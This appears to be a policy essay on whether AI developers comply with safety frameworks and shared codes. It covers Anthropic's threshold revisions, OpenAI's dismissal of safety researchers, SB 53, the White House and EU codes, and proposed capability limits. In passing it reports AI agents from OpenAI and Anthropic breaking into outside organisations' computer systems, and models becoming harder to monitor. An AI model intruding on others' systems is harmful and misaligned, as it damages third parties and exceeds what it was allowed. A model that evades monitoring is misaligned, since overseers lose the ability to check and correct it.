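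In the earlier formula, a careless rival raises C, the cost of complying, because a company that waits loses customers to that rival. Both companies' clauses relax the rule in this situation, which is also when it would have constrained them most. The companies argue that holding back alone wouldn't make the world safer. They may be right, because one more source may add little danger if a rival already offers the same dangerous ability to everyone. But each company judges for itself whether this is so, and it gains from relaxing the rule. The outside-pressure view predicts such clauses, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that writing a rule creates a strong sense of duty to follow it.

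Some rewrites make a policy stricter. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had loosened its own security standard's requirements on insiders, in the same month that it first released models under that standard.

Anthropic's weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons, but it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give these people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have crossed the old one.

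### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed several times, and the company has now crossed it. One criterion in the current version is whether AI is likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In an example Anthropic gives, progress normally increases effective computing power ninefold each year. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

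Under Anthropic's July 2026 revision, AI tools could speed up research a great deal without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in the August Risk Report.

The revision kept Anthropic below the threshold only briefly, though its timing looks convenient. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from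 Lagging Indicators*, explains that the determination was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Unless one of the two delay promises applied, Anthropic did more than its policy required. It paused nine months after dropping an earlier promise to do so if safeguards weren't adequate. So the strictness of a company's policy isn't enough to predict what the company will do. But outsiders could not have counted on a pause that depended on the company's choice.

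### What staff know and accept

No published study seems to have measured whether AI staff who help write their company's safety policy follow it better than colleagues who don't. There also seems to be no independent, representative survey of whether staff at the leading companies know, accept and follow these policies. The evidence on individuals therefore comes mostly from other software engineers.

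In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the effect of a code of ethics written by a large professional association for computing. They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code when answering. This made no detectable difference to their decisions. Like the American nursing-home study, the result suggests that knowing a rule isn't enough to change what people do. However, the participants hadn't helped to write the code, and the dilemmas were imaginary.

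Engineers may also accept a rule but lack the power to act on it. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work. Job worries and their organisations' incentives limited what they did about those concerns. The participants chose to talk about ethics, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that asking engineers to help write a testing rule won't achieve much if a manager can overrule them at launch.

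To address this, Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer can receive the reports, and the board gets an update every quarter. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomes the publication of the reporting procedure but describes the policy as partial in its title. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, and it published the updated procedure in March.

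However, staff can only report what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its fully unredacted Risk Reports with everyone who had regular clearance. Since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with few redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

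Staff do seem to argue about safety judgements. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages and asked it to review the company's August report. The model wrote that the decision to raise one of the risk ratings was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An AI model's account of its developer's discussions is unusual evidence, but Anthropic chose to publish it. The account shows that senior staff had a say in the decision, but it gives no information about more junior engineers.

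### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was partly about how much of a voice safety staff have. The company confirmed dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't give more specific reasons.

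The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

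OpenAI says it enforced a rule about confidential information, while the researchers say they were doing safety work that the company had given them. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had.

The dismissals' effect on other staff depends on what those staff believe happened. Procedural justice theory predicts that people who see a colleague punished for speaking will feel less valued and less bound by the company's rules, even if the punishment was justified for reasons they can't see. OpenAI could reduce that risk by explaining its reasons for the dismissals more fully or letting an independent person review them. The dismissals could also make staff more guarded with evaluators, who need candid answers to find out whether a company follows its policy.

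### When the law enforces a company's own words

Since California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, it has been illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following the framework. It specifies what the framework must cover, such as how the company sets its danger thresholds, but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be.

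New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It requires large developers to publish their approach to safety and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so developers have not yet had to comply with it.

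In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework called for safeguards at that level in case a model acted against its developers' intentions. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place.

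OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it believed this model couldn't do that. The state attorney general's office, which enforces the law, wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

Unclear wording made a breach hard to prove, as the word "suitable" did in the Vietnamese chemicals rule. But unlike the truck drivers, OpenAI had written its own rule and so could say what it meant. A court might instead interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts. That would give companies a reason to write more clearly.

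### Whether legal force leads to weaker policies

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose its framework contains 40 promises that outsiders can check, and it has a 5% chance of missing each one in a given year. It would expect to miss two a year, for which California's law could fine it up to $2 million. With only ten promises, it would expect to miss one every two years, and its fines would average up to $500,000 a year.

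SB 53's framework requirement applies to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, so the saving of $1.5 million is at most 0.3% of their revenue, even if the state detects and fully penalises every breach. A lawsuit might worry executives more, because it could force them to hand over internal records and damage the company's reputation.

Companies can also keep a demanding voluntary policy and write a separate document for the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers California's law, SB 53, and the EU code. OpenAI says there that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise covers SB 53 in documents separate from its voluntary policy, and lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside that policy.

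This separation lets a company set itself an ambitious goal without making every missed target illegal. But it also means that SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework may not apply to the most ambitious promises in the company's voluntary policy. Other laws may still apply to them. For example, Anthropic reported its research threshold in a document for investors, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors.

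SB 53 gives companies an incentive to write weaker policies, but the timing of the changes doesn't show whether it has had that effect. OpenAI loosened its framework five months before the law passed. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise less than two months after the law took effect, but gave competition as the reason. Google DeepMind tightened its security standard after the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues had already found many vague commitments in 2025, before any company could be fined for breaking one.

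To check whether companies promise less when they can be punished, researchers could have outsiders grade versions of each framework from before and after the law, without telling them which came first. The outsiders would need to grade the legal and voluntary documents separately. If the legal documents were consistently weaker than the voluntary ones, that would suggest companies do promise less. The laws could reduce the problem by setting a minimum standard, as California's 2026 recommendations propose.

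### How to test the question inside a laboratory

To find out whether helping to write safety rules makes AI staff follow them, researchers would need better records than companies publish. For each rule, they would need to know who drafted it, who commented on it, and when it changed. For each model, they would need to know when every required test started and finished, whether anyone waived it, and when the company released the model.

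The researchers could then compare what staff did with two versions of the rule: the one in force when work on the model began and the one in force at its release. Here is an invented example with 100 releases:

| What staff did | Releases |
|---|---|
| Met both versions | 80 |
| Met only the version in force at release | 12 |
| Met only the version in force at the start | 3 |
| Met neither | 5 |

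The company could truthfully report 92% compliance, although only 83% of releases met the rule that applied when the work began. Independent experts would have to judge whether each change improved the rule or only made it easier to meet.

These records would show how often a company rewrites its rules under pressure, but not whether staff follow a rule *because* they helped write it. To test that, the researchers could borrow the design of the English study of family doctors. Each safety team would write one rule and receive another, with a lottery deciding which one it wrote. Outside experts would make the rules equally strict. All teams would get the same briefing on both rules, so that they wouldn't know more about the one they wrote.

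If 20 teams each applied each of the two rules 25 times in a year, the researchers could compare 500 cases of teams applying their own rule with 500 of teams applying somebody else's. A careful team is probably careful every time, so the cases wouldn't be independent, and the comparison would be less precise than one based on 1,000 independent cases. But comparing each team with itself would remove most of the selection effect.

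Some of the data for such a trial may already exist. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for problems. An evaluator with the kind of access METR has had could use the logs to check whether a team ran the whole test or a shortened one. But constant logging, like strict inspections, could hide any effect of authorship, so the most useful logs would be of routine work that staff didn't expect anyone to check.

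## Do AI companies follow codes they helped to draft?

A shared code, unlike a company's own safety policy, binds companies that had very different roles in drafting it. This should make it possible to compare companies that helped shape the code with those that only signed it, but the evidence so far allows only a rough comparison.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, labeling AI-generated images and audio, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

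*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague.

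The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%.

Scores also varied a lot between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but many got full marks only because they don't make image or audio models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

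These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, because the details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The scores can also be too generous, because a company could earn a point by describing a safeguard its staff rarely use. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company did other things that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

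### Early and late signatories

Only the July signatories could have negotiated the original text. The other companies, which signed the existing text, scored much lower.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
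| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

The gap between the July and September 2023 groups is about 24 points, or roughly seven of the 30 indicators. It is very weak evidence that helping to write a code makes companies follow it. We would expect a gap if that were true, but the groups also differ in many other ways that could explain it.

Six of the seven July signatories, and none of the later ones, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models. Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The start-up Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. Outside the Forum, there is therefore no sign that July signatories did better than later ones, though this comparison rests on one company.

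Forum members had several advantages unrelated to authorship. Most are very large companies that can afford policy staff to write and publish safety documents. They all build advanced models, the main subject of the commitments, while some later signatories largely don't develop models and so had few weights to protect. The Forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Membership itself earned points, because Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a way of sharing information about risks.

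The text may also have suited the early signatories better. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and named OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan among the models a new one had to surpass. A company with a weaker model might never have had to do anything. In September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments fitted their business practices better. If so, those companies may have promised what they were already doing.

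The scores have no baseline. The researchers' automated search looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so companies may have earned some points for things they did before promising to do them. To find out whether the commitments changed anything, researchers would have to score the same companies' conduct before July 2023, along with that of similar companies that never signed.

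### The Seoul commitments

Leading AI developers made another set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) summarises them as testing models before deployment, investing in safety research, and stopping development if the company can't guarantee safety. The commitments came with no oversight mechanism and little guidance on how to carry them out. Nobody seems to have scored each signatory on them, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

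The main promise AI developers made at the Seoul summit was to publish a safety framework. The leading developers have done so, but publishing a framework doesn't show that they follow it.

The Seoul commitments have the same weakness as the companies' own policies because each company writes its own framework. Anthropic signed the commitments at Seoul and rewrote its policy in February 2026. Whether the rewrite broke its commitment depends on how one interprets the commitment, and no organisation is responsible for deciding.

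### Who wrote the EU's code

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models is a stronger test because a law backs it. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of these models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left those duties rather vague. The code fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

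Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in some way. The experts received 354 written submissions after the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

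| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Independent chairs and vice-chairs | Write each draft and choose which comments to accept |
| Companies that develop general-purpose models | Comment like everybody else, and also meet the chairs in separate workshops during each round |
| Civil society, academics, rights holders and other businesses | Comment in writing, attend online working groups and answer polls |
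| The Commission and national governments | Decide whether the finished code was good enough |

The European Commission planned the separate workshops from the start. In its call for participants, it said it would invite developers because they were the "main addressees" of the code, and it promised to share the minutes with everyone (European Commission, 2024). The AI Act gives developers the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one, so some of the imbalance came from the law rather than from lobbying during the drafting.

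The companies' role was closer to negotiation than to consultation, although formally they were only consulted and nobody outside the group of experts had a vote. They had power because the code was voluntary, and it would have been an embarrassment if the main companies had refused to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

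However, the Commission could write common rules itself if the code proved inadequate. Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission should stop measuring success by signatures, because this let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign.

### The complaint about access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. It reports that about 350 organisations had no access to the developers' workshops. In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions through an online platform and voted on which ones the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) should answer. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking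 slot before they had seen the draft. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the complaint. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's call for participants, which offered developers workshops that nobody else could attend.

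Other parts of the complaint are harder to check. The investigation's sources said that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, although the European Commission had repeated in December 2024 that it would share them. Even if shared, the minutes would have given limited detail, because the Commission planned to keep them high-level and held the discussions under a rule that stops participants from revealing who said what.

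Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This is true, since only about 30 companies were on the reported list for the workshops. But a campaigner who can vote for a question in a meeting of hundreds has less chance to persuade the drafters than a company that meets them in a small group. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) adds that some people praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept others out.

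The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another belonged to Accenture, which earns a lot from AI services. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and sometimes summarised the comments that went to the drafters. A biased summary could have affected the text, but the groups didn't present evidence of one.

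### What changed between drafts

Better access matters for the content of the code only if companies used it to change the text. These are some of the changes that critics have pointed to:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that companies had to check for | A risk to consider in some cases (third draft) |
| Data obtained from others | Companies had to check its copyright status | Companies make "reasonable efforts" to get information about it (third draft) |
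| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | Companies make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk (third draft) |
| Staff who report violations | Specific provisions to protect them | A reference to existing EU law, which probably doesn't cover staff outside the EU (final code) |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of influence. Google and Microsoft both asked for it in lobbying papers, in identical words, and the change appeared in the third draft. On copyright, the companies had objected that the earlier wording would make them prove their innocence. A "reasonable efforts" requirement is also much harder to enforce than a ban.

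This doesn't quite establish that lobbying caused the changes. The Commission had already turned towards deregulation, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had promised that the code wouldn't add any extra burden. The US government also wrote to the Commission, pressing it to weaken the code, but that letter came in April 2025, after the third draft, so it can't explain the changes in that draft. Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code in the months before publication.

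One way to judge whether the changes went too far is to compare the code with the AI Act. If a statute's aims are a fair measure of the public interest, as Carpenter suggests, then a code that requires less than the Act has moved away from the public interest. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament argued that the drafts did this, complaining that the drafters were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that Parliament had agreed to (ANSA, 2025).

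Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reports that one member, Sergey Lagodinsky, later made a more specific complaint to the European Ombudsman, about an exemption in the code for companies that lack data on their energy use. Lagodinsky said the Act contains no such exemption. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* shows that the Ombudsman asked the Commission about possible discrepancies between the code and the Act. Her questions are not a finding that the code is too weak, and the complaint concerns energy data rather than catastrophic risk.

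The code is still more demanding than the companies' earlier joint promises. Soder and Prović point out that it specifies which risks companies must test for, when they must test, and how they must document the results, while the earlier voluntary commitments left most of this open. A company could therefore have weakened the drafts and still ended up with stricter rules than it had before.

### Who signed, and who didn't

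When the code came out, Virkkunen promoted it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", IAPP reported.

Most large Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek aren't on the list.

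Meta refused to sign the code despite having had access to the drafting process. It was reportedly among the companies invited to the developers' workshops, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also sent officials a confidential paper in which it called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The third draft then gave companies several things they had asked for, but Meta still objected. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers.

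Meta had a say in the code, saw the text move in its direction, and still rejected the result. This is evidence against the idea that participation produces acceptance, though it comes from only one company. Meta may have thought the concessions were too small, like the Vietnamese firms that took part and felt ignored. The text may also have hardly mattered to Meta's decision. Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the code was finished, and they think some US companies refused in order to show support for the US government. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the February announcement as conditional on big changes, which would make it look more like bargaining.

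### Why signing shows so little

Signing the code makes things easier for the other companies, so they may have signed for that reason rather than because they had helped to write it and felt bound by it.

A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it obeys the Act. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and that they would benefit from "increased trust". It also said that if a signatory was slow to carry out all the commitments, it wouldn't necessarily count that as breaking them. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

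Suppose that following the code costs a company €10 million a year. Meeting the Act in its own way would cost €8 million, plus €4 million for legal analysis and answering the AI Office's questions. The company would sign the code to save €2 million, even if it had no respect for the drafting process.

Companies have other selfish reasons to sign. Chatham House thinks many signed to avoid the risk of breaking the law or damaging their reputations. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American courts might treat a company's failure to follow the code as negligence if its AI causes harm. The commitment is also easy to escape, because a company can withdraw its signature at any time.

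A company that refuses to sign may still follow the rules. Meta didn't sign, but it still has to obey the Act, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. If Meta complied as well as the signatories, that would suggest that the law matters more than signing, but nobody has published the information needed to compare them.

### What happened after signing

In January 2026 the signatories set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently. This gives them some influence, even after the text was final, over what vague phrases such as "reasonable efforts" mean in practice. The public groups that took part in the drafting may find this stage harder to follow because it involves many small questions of interpretation.

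The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about their duties to manage large-scale risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity,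 safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen wouldn't name the companies.

In October, a report said the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the code (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Over the summer, AI agents from both companies had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. According to the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, hadn't independently verified the report.

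Later news supports part of it. A spokesperson said in November that the Commission had asked both companies for more information about the incidents, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

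The reported exchange fits the view that outside pressure matters. If the report is right, two companies that had signed the code gave the regulator less than it needed when they could choose what to send, and the regulator then had to use its legal powers to ask for more. This doesn't prove that either company broke the code or the Act. The Commission hasn't announced a finding, and some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing.

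On a more generous reading, the AI Office may have asked for details that the companies hadn't realised it wanted or were still working out. A fair test would compare companies that had shaped the relevant parts of the code with companies that hadn't, looking at routine duties that apply to every company, such as filing safety reports on time.

The AI Office may not be able to run such a test soon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. In an open letter in November, three civil society organisations and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in safety tests.

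### Limits on capability

AI companies are now discussing a rule that could restrict them much more than a code about testing and paperwork. On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its pause, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

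Such limits need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to 50%, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit would therefore be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they have the right safeguards.

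Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected to using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it any better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

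These are good objections, and few people outside the leading companies know enough to make them with confidence. That is the best argument for having the companies help write the rule. But each company can also work out which measure would restrict its rivals first. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI chose perplexity, or Anthropic opposed it, for that reason. Outsiders would need the companies' unpublished results, including those for unreleased models, to check which company a given limit would stop first.
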